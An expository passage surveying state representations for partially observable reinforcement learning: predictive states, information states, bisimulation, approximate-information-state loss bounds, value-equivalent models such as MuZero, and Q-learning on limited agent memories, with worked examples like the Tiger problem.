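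One of the eight is a robot that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for loading at one end when empty and for unloading at the other when loaded. It can tell whether it is at either end but not whether it has a load. The load never affects an observation, so five core tests are enough for the ten hidden states, and their forecasts do not distinguish a loaded robot from an empty one. The closest reward function that can be expressed using these forecasts gives 0.5 at each end regardless of the load, and the best plan under that function is to go to one end and stay there.

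Baisero and Amato could solve six of the eight problems exactly. The table shows each policy's true average return over 1,000 runs of 100 steps.

| Problem | Random actions | Planning with the POMDP | Planning with forecasts and the closest rewards | Planning with reward-predictive states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven/hell | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Line with two goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
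| Load/unload | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Paint | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Parr | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Stand-tiger | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 |

The last column shows their remedy, a reward-predictive state, which adds forecasts of rewards. Each of these forecasts is the probability of a test multiplied by the expected reward of one further action after it. In the problem with two identical-looking states, the summary could hold the constant 1 and the expected reward of A, which is 0 at the start, −1 after A and 1 after B. The summary still never has more entries than there are hidden states.

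An older remedy treats the reward as part of the observation, so the tests being forecast include rewards. The policy may then depend on seeing rewards, which may not be available after training. A reward-predictive state avoids this because the agent updates it from actions and observations alone.

### Learning the forecasts from data

Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, learn a predictive state without first finding core tests. Their method factorises a matrix of estimated probabilities:

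1. Collect many short runs with random actions, and split each into a past, one middle step and a future.
2. Estimate a matrix P of the joint probabilities of pasts and futures. For each action a and observation o, estimate a matrix Pₐₒ of the joint probabilities of a past, then o after a, then a future.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to P, which finds the combinations of tests that account for most of its variation. Keep the n strongest as the columns of a matrix U.
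4. For each a and o, use regression to find the matrix Bₐₒ that best turns UᵀP into UᵀPₐₒ.

The state b is then a list of n weighted combinations of test probabilities. After action a and observation o, the agent multiplies b by Bₐₒ and divides by the forecast probability of o. P has the same rank limit as the full matrix of histories and tests, so n need not exceed the number of core tests. With enough data, the estimates converge to the true model, up to a change of coordinates that does not change any forecast. The method cannot get stuck in local optima. However, the agent must either choose its actions without regard to its observations while collecting data or reweight the counts.

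Boots and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square arena with coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot's only input was a 16 × 16 colour image, or 768 numbers. It could turn 15 degrees either way or keep its heading, while moving forward or staying in place. From 10,000 random runs of seven steps each, they learned a state made up of five numbers. They then used regression to fit a reward for facing the blue wall as a function of this state, and planned with Perseus.

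The robot reached the goal from 78 of 100 random starts. From the other 22 it got stuck repeating actions that cancelled each other, such as turning left and then right. Boots and colleagues report that the successful paths were close in length to the shortest possible paths, which they computed using the robot's true position. This comparison leaves out the failures, but the result is notable for a model learned from raw images.

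The matrices grow with the number of different pasts and futures in the data. In *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States*, Hamilton, Fard and Pineau (2013) therefore shrink them before the decomposition by multiplying them by random matrices. This works well when most tests are impossible after any given history, as in the partially observable version of Pac-Man, where only about 0.018% of the entries in a typical column were nonzero. In a maze with 47 states and 81 possible observations, the compressed models took a fraction of the time to build and made better long-range predictions than the uncompressed model.

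Hamilton and colleagues had mixed results on control. In the maze, all the predictive models did far better than a memoryless controller, which used only the latest observation, but in Pac-Man the memoryless controller did better. When they made food scarcer and removed the player's sense of where it was, a compressed model did better. In a simulation of conservation work for a migratory shorebird, the agent chose each year which of three feeding sites to protect from rising seas. The best compressed model earned 3.7% more discounted reward and 4.6% more total reward than random choice, while the memoryless controller did no better than random choice.

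### Objections and replies

A predictive state must forecast everything the agent can observe, whether or not it matters. In the heated room with a television, the core tests must cover the picture as well as the temperature. If the temperature alone needs 10 core tests and the picture alone needs 50, a linear state for both can need as many as 500, because the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the separate probabilities. Defenders can reply that complete forecasts prepare an agent for any later goal that depends on observations. Another option is to forecast less, as in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014), which aims for models that make chosen predictions without describing every possible future.

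Estimates from limited data can also be unstable. After many growls from the right in the Tiger problem, L is close to 0.15 and R to 0.85. If the learner estimates the weight −0.1275 as −0.16, the update after a left growl gives L a probability of about −0.03. Boots and colleagues avoid this by replacing very low forecasts with a small positive number. Hamilton and colleagues argue that compression also helps, because it reduces random error while adding only a small systematic error. They acknowledge that such methods may need a lot of data. In their scarce-food version of Pac-Man, one of the three types of random matrix did no better than the memoryless controller.

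Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, raise a different problem. If the goal is a particular hidden state, a predictive model has no way to attach a reward to that state, so the agent has to learn a new model when the goal changes. They recover transition and observation probabilities from a learned predictive model. On the Tiger problem and a small maze, planning with the recovered POMDP worked about as well as planning with the predictive model.

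The recovered model helped in a hallway where the goal was a middle position with ambiguous readings. When Shaw and colleagues attached rewards to observations, the planner could not distinguish being in the middle from uncertainty about its position, and it made unnecessary resets. Attaching the reward to the recovered state fixed this once there was enough data. In a second hallway, where the readings identified the middle, rewards on observations worked, and rewards on the state did worse when data were scarce.

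Shaw and colleagues also support part of the original case for forecasts. They construct two POMDPs that have different transition probabilities but give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions. No amount of data on actions and observations could show which one is correct. Their method therefore recovers some hidden states only as groups whose members look alike.

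### Predictive states in recent neural models

Work in 2026 mostly uses the idea in neural networks, without an explicit list of tests. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) applies it to text environments, where an agent reads descriptions and types actions. The network must keep only the differences between histories that affect future outcomes. Each outcome includes both the observation and the reward, so the state must forecast both. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses predictions as a state to transfer skills between tasks.

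*VJEPA* (2026) presents a probabilistic world model as a neural predictive state. Its network predicts a learned representation of the future input rather than the input itself, so it doesn't have to forecast every pixel. But the agent can no longer check each number in its state against an observation, which was part of the original appeal of predictive states. The training also uses no rewards, so the state may not determine them.

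Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, proposes a check for models of this family. If older history still helps predict the errors left after forecasting from the current state, the state has lost information needed for the forecast. A separate penalty on how much the state retains about the past keeps it small.

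## Keeping only what rewards and the next summary need

Beliefs and predictive states both include the television picture in the heated room. Reward sufficiency and self-prediction let the agent drop it, along with anything else that affects neither the expected reward nor the next summary. Planning then covers fewer cases, and an agent that learns from experience needs fewer trials because it treats more situations as the same.

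### The noisy television

Suppose the room is either cold or warm and the television shows one of 50 pictures, each of which depends only on the one before. The agent sees both the temperature and the picture. A warm room gives a reward of 1 per step, and heating costs 0.5. If the agent heats, the room is warm at the next step with probability 0.9. If it does not, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.5 and a cold room stays cold. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to heat only when the room is cold, and the values satisfy

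V(warm) = 1 + 0.9 [0.5 V(warm) + 0.5 V(cold)]

V(cold) = −0.5 + 0.9 [0.9 V(warm) + 0.1 V(cold)]

The solution is about 5.04 for a warm room and 3.93 for a cold one. A planner that also tracks the picture has 100 states instead of two and computes each value 50 times.

Subramanian and colleagues point out that the irrelevant part of the state may depend on the relevant part, as long as the reverse is not true. For example, if the television flickered when the room was cold, the temperature would still be an information state, because the agent sees the temperature directly. But if the temperature were hidden, the flicker would be evidence about it, and an agent that ignored the picture would lose information.

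The television causes more trouble for an agent that learns its summary. A camera image has thousands of pixels and a thermometer gives one number, so a network that must reconstruct its observations will devote most of its capacity to the picture. *VJEPA* describes a small test of this kind, in which models that predicted their own representation filtered out a highly variable distraction, while the representations of models that reconstructed observations collapsed. So self-prediction can remove noise, but a programme with a regular plot is as predictable as the temperature, and training without rewards does not push the network to drop it.

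### Compressing the belief with a linear map

Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier introduced value-directed compression in 2002. Given a known POMDP, it finds the smallest set of weighted sums of the belief that still gives the value of every plan. For each action a and observation o, let Gₐₒ be the table with entries T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a). The method works like the search for core tests, but starts from the reward lists r(·, a), one for each action, with one number per hidden state. It multiplies each list it keeps by each table Gₐₒ. For each starting state, this gives the probability of seeing o after a, times the expected value of the original list's entry for the next state, given a and o. The method keeps a list only if it is not a weighted sum of those already kept, and stops when it finds no more to keep.

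As with core tests, there are never more kept lists than hidden states. For each kept list f, the summary holds the number Σₛ b(s) f(s). The alpha-vector of any plan is built from rewards and repeated multiplications by Gₐₒ, so it is a weighted sum of the kept lists, and the plan's value is the same weighted sum of the numbers in the summary. The agent can update these numbers without the belief. The update scales all of them by the probability of the latest observation, which does not change which plan is best.

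For example, a machine may be good, worn or bad, producing 1, 0.5 or 0 per step. When it runs, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.2 and a worn one becomes bad with probability 0.1. Replacing it costs 2 and gives a good machine. The agent sees neither the condition nor the output. After one run, the expected output from the three starting conditions is 0.9, 0.45 and 0, which is 0.9 times the original list. After a replacement, it is 1 whatever the starting condition. The method therefore stops with two lists, output and replacement cost. The second gives −2 for every belief, so the agent only has to store the expected output x, which falls to 0.9x after a run and returns to 1 after a replacement.

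This merges very different beliefs. An agent that is certain the machine is worn and one that thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad both have x = 0.5, and every plan has the same value for both. If a warning light came on whenever the machine was bad, the two agents would have different chances of seeing it, and the summary would need a third number.

Linear compression does not automatically remove the television, because it preserves the value of every plan, even a pointless one. For example, the value of "heat if the next picture is a horse" depends on the current picture. The designer can avoid this by treating all observations with the same temperature as one observation, but must know beforehand that the picture is irrelevant.

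### Merging states that have the same future

Bisimulation merges two states if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each merged group with the same probability. A standard algorithm groups states by reward, then keeps splitting any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching the other groups until no group needs splitting. In the heated room, grouping by reward divides the 100 states into warm and cold. Neither group needs splitting, so the result is the two-state problem.

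Bisimulation of the hidden states merges none of the three machine conditions because they produce different outputs, although the expected output is a sufficient summary. Subramanian and colleagues describe how Castro, Panangaden and Precup extended the idea to beliefs in 2009. Two beliefs are equivalent if, for any choice of future actions, they give the same distribution of future observations and rewards. This is stricter than the requirement for an information state. The picture is part of the observations, so beliefs that differ only in the picture remain separate. The two beliefs about the machine also remain separate, because one gives an output of exactly 0.5 and the other gives 0 or 1. Reward sufficiency does not separate them because it compares only averages.

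Exact equality is also fragile, since two rooms whose rewards differ by 0.01 would never merge. Researchers therefore measure how far apart two states are:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

W(s, t, a) is the smallest average distance, measured by d, between the next states from s and from t, over all ways of pairing them that respect their probabilities. The equation has a unique solution, and the best values of s and t differ by at most d(s, t). If two rooms are identical except that every reward differs by 0.01, the distance between them is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. A planner can therefore merge states that are close together with bounded error.

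### When the conditions hold only approximately

A summary that an agent learns from data will rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. An approximate information state comes with a reward estimate r̂(z, a) and a transition estimate P̂(z′ | z, a), and for every history and action it satisfies

|E[r(s, a) | h] − r̂(σ(h), a)| ≤ ε

Σ |P(z′ | h, a) − P̂(z′ | σ(h), a)| ≤ δ, summed over z′

The second line uses the L1 distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The agent plans with r̂ and P̂ as if they were exact, which gives a value V̂(z) for each summary and a policy. Subramanian and colleagues prove that, from any history, this policy loses at most

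(2 / (1 − γ)) × (ε + γδρ)

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. Here ρ is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of V̂. (Some papers halve the distance and double ρ, which gives the same bound.)

The proof adds up errors over time. A wrong reward estimate adds at most ε per step. A wrong forecast of the next summary changes its expected value by at most δρ, because the two distributions differ by δ in total and no value is further than ρ from the midpoint of the range. This error applies from the next step, so it is discounted by γ. Summing the discounted errors over all steps gives at most (ε + γδρ)/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the planner may overrate its chosen plan and underrate the best plan, each by up to this amount.

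Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so no policy can earn more than 10. Let ε = 0.01 and ρ = 5, the largest value ρ could have in an accurate model. If δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.225) = 4.7, almost half of everything the agent could earn. If δ = 0.005, the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.0225) = 0.65. With δ = 0.05, a perfect reward estimate would lower the bound only from 4.7 to 4.5, so accurate forecasts matter much more here. The bound also falls when values are less spread out. With δ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, it is 1.1.

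The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem, with γ = 0.95, stops counting when one side leads by five growls. Planning with this summary still produces the optimal policy, which opens a door at a lead of two, so the agent loses nothing. However, leads of five and six share a summary. The best reward estimate for them is off by less than 0.01, but one contrary growl reduces a lead of five to four and a lead of six to five. No single forecast of the next summary fits both, so δ is at least 0.15. Since ρ is about 4.5, the bound allows a loss of 26, more than the 19.4 that the optimal policy earns.

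The L1 distance penalises confusing a lead of four with a lead of five as heavily as confusing five growls on the left with five on the right, even though the values at leads of four and five differ by only about 0.1. Subramanian and colleagues also give a sharper version of the bound that replaces δρ with the largest error in the expected value of the next summary. In this example that error is about 0.007, which lowers the bound to about 0.7.

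Suppose an agent rounds its belief so that the rounded probabilities differ from the true ones by at most 0.01 in total. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an earlier analysis bounded the loss at 20, which guarantees nothing because the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10. The result of Subramanian and colleagues lowers the bound to 5.6, which is still loose.

Both ε and δ must cover every history, however rare, so one badly summarised history can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. In *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) relax this requirement slightly by letting the errors vary over time and giving later ones less weight.

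### Training a network on the two errors

The two conditions also suggest a way to train a network. Subramanian and colleagues use a recurrent neural network as the memory. A second network predicts the reward and either the next summary or the next observation. Training minimises λ × (reward error)² + (1 − λ) × (prediction error)², where λ sets the relative weight of the two errors. The policy learns at the same time from the rewards it earns, but more slowly, so that the summary can adapt as the policy changes.

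The simplest prediction error measures only the distance between the predicted average and what actually follows, so a network trained on it learns only the average. In the Tiger problem, listening at a lead of zero moves the lead to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average is 0. The network cannot distinguish this from a growl that changes nothing. Subramanian and colleagues accept this simplification in their largest experiments because those tasks are random only in their starting layout.

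These experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees a 7 × 7 area in front of it but cannot see through walls or closed doors. Depending on the task, it has to cross the grid, or find a key, open a door and pick up an object. Across eleven tasks with five runs each, the agent with the prediction losses did better on most than the comparison agent, which used a recurrent memory and the PPO learning algorithm. The agent with the prediction losses learned nothing useful on the two tasks in which stepping on lava ends the episode. The comparison agent failed on the two larger key tasks and on both mazes with hidden or boxed keys.

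The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the added losses. The experiment didn't test the smallest possible summary either. A separate network first learned to compress the images by reconstructing them, and the agent then learned to predict the next observation, so a television in the grid would have taken up space in its memory.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues provide a better comparison. They tested R2D2, a strong agent that combines a recurrent memory with Q-learning, with and without the added losses. According to Sinha and Mahajan, adding the losses improved performance significantly on the larger and more complicated MiniGrid tasks. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also found a strong correlation between performance over time and the size of the loss. This is weaker evidence, since both tend to improve during any successful training.

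Some learning methods have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good they are. The agent needs the critic only during training, so a critic trained in a simulator can see the true hidden state while the actor sees only the history. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding the prediction losses to such a method gave no measurable improvement. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) may explain why. It proves that, for critics that are linear functions of their inputs, access to the state removes the errors that arise when the agent has the same memory in different situations. If the prediction losses help mainly by reducing those errors in the critic, they would help little when the critic sees the state.

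### Whether the agent needs a reward model

Subramanian and colleagues train their summary to predict rewards, but Ni and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary if the same network also learns the value of each action. Suppose the summary has the self-prediction property and the network's values are correct, so that Q(z, a) equals the best achievable value Q(h, a) for every history with that summary. By the definition of Q,

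E[r(s, a) | h] = Q(z, a) − γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′), summed over z′

The right-hand side depends only on z and a, so the summary has reward sufficiency and the agent can calculate the expected reward without a separate model. A constant summary also can't give correct action values unless all histories have the same ones.

Their method adds a single self-prediction loss to ordinary value learning. They hold the target fixed in each training update (stop-gradient), so the network cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. This discourages the network from producing the same summary for every history. They tested the method on fully observed tasks, tasks with distractions and POMDPs with rare rewards, and report that the results supported their theory.

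The argument holds only when the value estimates are accurate, and early in training they are not. If each Q-value is off by up to η, the reward calculated from them can be off by up to η + γη, or 1.9η when γ = 0.9. A reward model learns directly from each observed reward, whereas a value estimate also depends on other estimates.

The two positions also concern different designs. In the method of Subramanian and colleagues, only the prediction losses train the summary, so training the policy does not change it. Without the reward loss, such a summary could miss information that affects rewards, just as forecasts of observations miss the corridor robot's load. If value learning also trains the summary, it can make up for the missing reward model. The theorem shows that this can work, but not which design learns faster.

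### Models that only have to get values right

A model can also be built without the self-prediction requirement. A value-equivalent model gives the right values for the policies of interest, even if its states and transitions do not match the real ones. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two situations, worth 3 and 5. A model in which the action always leads to an imagined situation worth 4 is wrong about what will happen but gives the action the correct value.

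MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2020, uses this idea to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. One network turns recent observations into a summary. Another takes a summary and an action, and returns a reward and the next summary. A third uses a summary to estimate the value and suggest actions. During training, MuZero predicts several steps ahead along a sequence of actions that it actually took, and adjusts all the networks until the predicted rewards, values and action choices match the recorded targets. It does not reconstruct observations, so training does not push it to keep track of a television.

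Ni and colleagues classify MuZero as learning values and rewards but not self-prediction, and list it among methods for problems where the agent sees the state. MuZero's training never compares an imagined summary with the one the first network produces from the next real observation. A later program, EfficientZero, adds this comparison.

The original MuZero has a further limitation when observations are informative but unpredictable, because its model returns one next summary instead of a distribution. In the Tiger problem, two growls usually come from the same side, and the agent should then open the other door. But the model uses the same imagined summary whether both growls come from the left, both from the right or one from each side. Opening either door from that summary loses 45 on average, so a search inside the model never finds the plan of listening and then choosing a door based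 on the growls. The value network has to learn from experience that listening leads to higher rewards.

### Preserving only the comparison between actions

To choose an action, the agent needs to know which is better but not how good each one is. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out what this requires in a simple case. The agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leaves an object at an uncertain point Yₐ in the plane. The cost is the squared distance from the object to a goal g. For an action with average outcome mₐ and average squared length vₐ, both given the history, the expected cost is vₐ − 2g·mₐ + |g|². The last term is the same for both actions and cancels:

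cost of action 0 − cost of action 1 = (v₀ − v₁) − 2g·(m₀ − m₁)

Three numbers, one for the difference in v and two for the difference in m, determine the better action for every goal, however complicated the hidden state. The averages alone would not be enough. Suppose action 0 always leaves the object at (1, 0) and action 1 leaves it at (0, 0) or (2, 0) with equal probability. The average outcomes are the same, but v is 1 for action 0 and 2 for action 1, so action 0 is better by 1 for every goal.

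Meng and colleagues prove that three numbers is the smallest summary that can reproduce the cost difference with a formula of this type, provided that the histories and goals vary enough. A summary that preserved only which action is better might be smaller. Learning the three numbers is harder than using them, because the method trains on the outcomes of both actions from the same situation, which a simulator can supply but ordinary experience cannot.

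The result does not extend directly to a sequence of decisions. Suppose two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.8 after one history, and 0.2 and 0.1 after another. The difference is 0.1 both times, so a summary that keeps only differences merges the two histories. The agent can still choose the better action after either history. But an agent choosing one step earlier which history to aim for needs to know that the first is worth much more.

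Merging histories because they share a best action can also fail when every pair shares one but the whole group does not. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a program that decides whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or decline. Suppose asking and assisting are tied for best in one situation, asking and declining in another, and declining and assisting in a third. Any two of the situations share a best response, but all three do not. A program that checks only pairs could merge all three and then be wrong in at least one. Bisimulation avoids this error because it requires equal rewards and equal transitions, and equality carries over from pairs to whole groups.

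Li and Shen also measure how much a real summary loses. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal activity with a small number of active features, and gave the controller only two on/off features and the text of the governing policy. Human raters scored the responses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On 96 situations from policy areas not used for fitting, the best possible controller with this input had an average loss 0.117 higher than one that knew the full situation. With a second autoencoder, the difference was 0.108.

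As an illustration, Li and Shen afterwards picked two requests with identical features. In the first, the user wanted help with an accessible meeting, and in the second, the user wanted fabricated documents. Assisting with the first and declining the second gives an average loss of 0.05. A controller that cannot tell them apart does best by declining both, with a loss of 0.31. Better training cannot remove such a loss, because the controller's input is the same for both requests.

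## Keeping a limited or learned memory without a model

Updating a belief requires a model, which people who train agents usually don't have. Even with a model, the update can be too slow for a robot's small onboard computer. The usual practice is therefore to choose an agent state, a memory that the agent can update from its actions and observations alone, and then look for the policy that earns the most reward with that memory. The memory may satisfy neither reward sufficiency nor self-prediction, in which case the theorem for information states doesn't guarantee that planning or learning with it will work.

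### Windows, controllers and networks

The simplest memory is a window of the last n observations and the actions between them, like the four frames that DQN used. It needs no training, but the agent loses whatever falls outside it. A Tiger agent that opens a door whenever the last two growls came from the same side will open the right-hand door after right-left-left, when left leads by only one growl. It earns about 2.3 per round on average, compared with 4 for an agent that waits for a lead of two. A longer window helps, but no fixed length reproduces the optimal policy, because alternating growls can fill any window and the agent then can't tell whether the lead is zero or one.

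A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory values, or nodes. Each node has an action, and a table gives the next node for each node and observation. Five nodes, one for each lead from −2 to 2, are enough for the optimal Tiger policy. A window is a controller whose table the designer fixes in advance. In general, the designer or an algorithm has to find the table too, which makes the search much larger. With ten nodes and two observations there are 10²⁰ possible tables, not counting the choice of action for each node.

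A recurrent neural network replaces the nodes with a list of numbers and the table with a learned function. A transformer instead keeps what is in effect a long window of past inputs, up to a maximum length, and learns how much weight to give each one.

### A fixed rule can lose to a clock

Sinha and Mahajan use a small example to show how much an agent can lose with a poor memory. The hidden states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent starts in state 1. In each state, one of two actions is right. The right action earns 1 and moves the agent to the next state, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to state 1. Action A is right in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and action B is right everywhere else. The agent sees only whether its state is odd or even, and it remembers nothing else. It therefore has four fixed deterministic rules to choose from:

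| Rule | Rewards | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1, 1, −1, then the same again | 4.02 |
| A when odd, B when even | 1, −1, then the same again | 0.53 |
| B when odd, either action when even (two rules) | −1 at every step | −10 |

The best fixed deterministic rule earns (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), because the agent makes its first mistake in state 3 and then starts over. But nothing in this problem is random, so the agent could ignore its observations, play A, A, B, A, B, B, A and so on by the clock, and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Choosing at random doesn't close the gap, since in simulations by Sinha and Mahajan the best fixed random rule earned about as much as the best deterministic one.

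A rule that changes for ever has infinitely many parts to learn. As a compromise, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, consider rules that repeat every L steps, so the agent needs only a clock that counts to L. They searched all deterministic rules of this kind in the example:

| Period L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
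| Best total | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

With a period of 3, the agent can act correctly in states 1 to 5. The best rule then takes the wrong action in state 6, because this returns the agent to state 1 just as its cycle restarts. If the agent took the right action there, it would earn 1 twice more and then make a mistake in state 8, which would return it to state 1 at the wrong point in the cycle and give a total of only 7.03. A longer period isn't always better, since a rule with period 4 can't copy one with period 3. Only periods that are multiples of L are certain to do at least as well as period L.

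Letting the rule change with time can also replace a very long window. In a T-shaped maze, the agent learns at the start which of two goals is correct, then must walk down a corridor of 2n identical cells before it can turn. Sinha and colleagues show that a fixed rule needs a window of more than 2n steps to reach the correct goal, whereas one that varies with time and repeats every 3 steps can reach it for any n.

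### A random rule can beat every deterministic one

The other example has three hidden states and only one observation. The first action earns −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and the second always earns −0.5. Because the agent's memory never changes, a fixed rule is just a probability p of taking the second action. For each p, the hidden state is a Markov chain, so the rule's value follows from a few linear equations. With γ = 0.9, Sinha and Mahajan find that the best p is about 0.39, which does better than either deterministic rule, p = 0 or p = 1.

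A smaller example from game theory, the absent-minded driver, shows why this happens. A driver passes two junctions that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. If he drives on with probability q at each junction, he gets 4q(1 − q) + q² on average, which is largest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3. To get 4 he has to drive on at the first junction and turn off at the second, and since he can't tell them apart, he can only do this by choosing at random.

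If he could count junctions, he would turn off at the second and get 4. Sinha and Mahajan prove more generally that, among rules that may change with time, the best deterministic rule does as well as the best random one, whatever the memory. Randomness therefore helps only an agent whose rule has to stay the same over time.

### Why dynamic programming breaks down

Dynamic programming on histories works because the agent never forgets, so the value of a history doesn't depend on the policy that led to it. An agent that forgets loses this property, because several histories can lead to the same memory state and the agent's policy affects how often each one occurs.

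In the driver's case, the chance that the junction he has reached is the first is 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability that he drives on. This is 0.6 if q is 2/3 and 0.5 if he always drives on. He therefore can't work out what turning off is worth without already knowing his policy, which the calculation was meant to find. Sinha and Mahajan point out that control theorists would class this as a decentralised problem. The agent at different times is like a team whose members know different things and can't pool what they know.

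When the model is known, there are two ways round this. In the first, a designer plans the whole run in advance without observing any of it. The designer tracks the joint probability of each hidden state and memory value, and at each step picks a rule that assigns an action to every memory value. The model and the chosen rule determine the next probabilities, so dynamic programming can find the best time-varying rule. However, with ten memory values and four actions there are about a million rules to compare at every step, so the method is practical only for toy problems.

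The other way keeps a single randomised rule and improves it gradually. The hidden state and the memory value together form a Markov chain, so the designer can compute the rule's value exactly and adjust its probabilities to raise that value. This ends at a rule that no small change improves, which may not be the best one.

### Q-learning on an agent state

Without a model, the agent has to learn from experience. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(z, a), one for each memory value and action. After taking action a at z, receiving reward r and arriving at z′, the agent updates one entry:

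Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action at z′. The update treats z as if it were the visible state of an MDP, even when it isn't.

The estimates still settle down. Sinha and colleagues prove this for an agent that gathers data with a fixed policy μ, on two conditions:

1. The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
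2. Under μ, the hidden state, observation, memory and action settle into a stable long-run distribution in which every pair (z, a) keeps occurring.

Let ζ(s | z) be the long-run share of the time spent at memory z in which the hidden state is s. The estimates converge to the solution of an ordinary MDP on the memory values, in which the reward for action a at z is Σₛ ζ(s | z) r(s, a) and the transition probabilities are averaged in the same way. If the memory is an information state, these averages are the same under any policy that tries every action. For any other memory, ζ(s | z) can depend on μ, so the agent may learn a different solution from data collected under a different policy.

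A problem from Singh and colleagues, in which two states look identical, shows how badly Q-learning without memory can turn out. The right action is A in state 1 and B in state 2. It earns 1 and switches the state, while the wrong action loses 1 and leaves the state unchanged. Suppose the agent gathers data by choosing A 20% of the time. It then spends 80% of its time in state 1, because only A leaves that state. On average A earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and B earns −0.6. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges to 6 for A and 4.8 for B, so the agent learns always to choose A, which earns a discounted total of −8 at best. If the agent had chosen A 80% of the time, it would have learned always to choose B, with the same result, because the action it takes less often looks better.

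Sinha and colleagues found the same dependence in a problem with six hidden states, two observations and two actions. The agent remembered only its latest observation. They gathered data with three policies, ran Q-learning 25 times for each, and computed the true value of each rule it learned. They then repeated the experiment with rules of period 2, in which the agent alternates between two tables.

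| Rules | Best possible | Learned from first policy | Learned from second policy | Learned from third policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.63 | 0.00 | 1.06 | 2.63 |
| Period 2 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

The second policy chose each action half the time. The other two chose actions with probabilities that depended on the observation and, for period 2, also on the clock. For each type of rule, Q-learning found the best one from one set of data and a poor one from the others. Another drawback of using a period is that the agent updates each of its L tables only once every L steps. Nobody yet knows how to choose a good data-gathering policy in advance. The proof also does not cover the usual practice, in which the agent mostly follows its current estimates, so that μ changes as it learns.

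Q-learning always ends with a deterministic rule. To get a random one, many algorithms add a bonus for unpredictable choices. This replaces the maximum in the update with a smooth version, and the agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(z, a)). *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves that this version converges too, and that its limit also depends on the data-gathering policy. In the two-state problem with 20% A in the data and β = 1, the agent learns to choose A about 77% of the time and loses about 0.29 per step in the long run. Always choosing A loses 1 per step, and choosing by a fair coin loses nothing.

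Actor-critic methods, which adjust a randomised policy directly, are also affected. According to Sinha and Mahajan, the critic learns the policy's value in the averaged MDP, so the updates move the policy towards a higher value in that MDP instead of in the real problem.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, study agents that plan in an estimated model with a smaller discount factor γ than the one used to evaluate them. Such an agent gives too little weight to distant rewards, but errors in its model have less time to add up. Their results suggest that a shorter planning horizon may help especially under partial observability. But they assume that the compressed history still determines the belief, so their analysis doesn't cover a memory that has lost information about the state.

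### Recurrent networks and transformers in practice

These warnings concern poor memories, and practitioners respond by making the memory large enough that little is lost. For years, recurrent agents still tended to do worse than algorithms designed for particular types of POMDP. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, attributed much of this gap to implementation. With careful choices of architecture and settings, a plain recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher final scores than the specialised methods in 18 of the 21 environments they tested.

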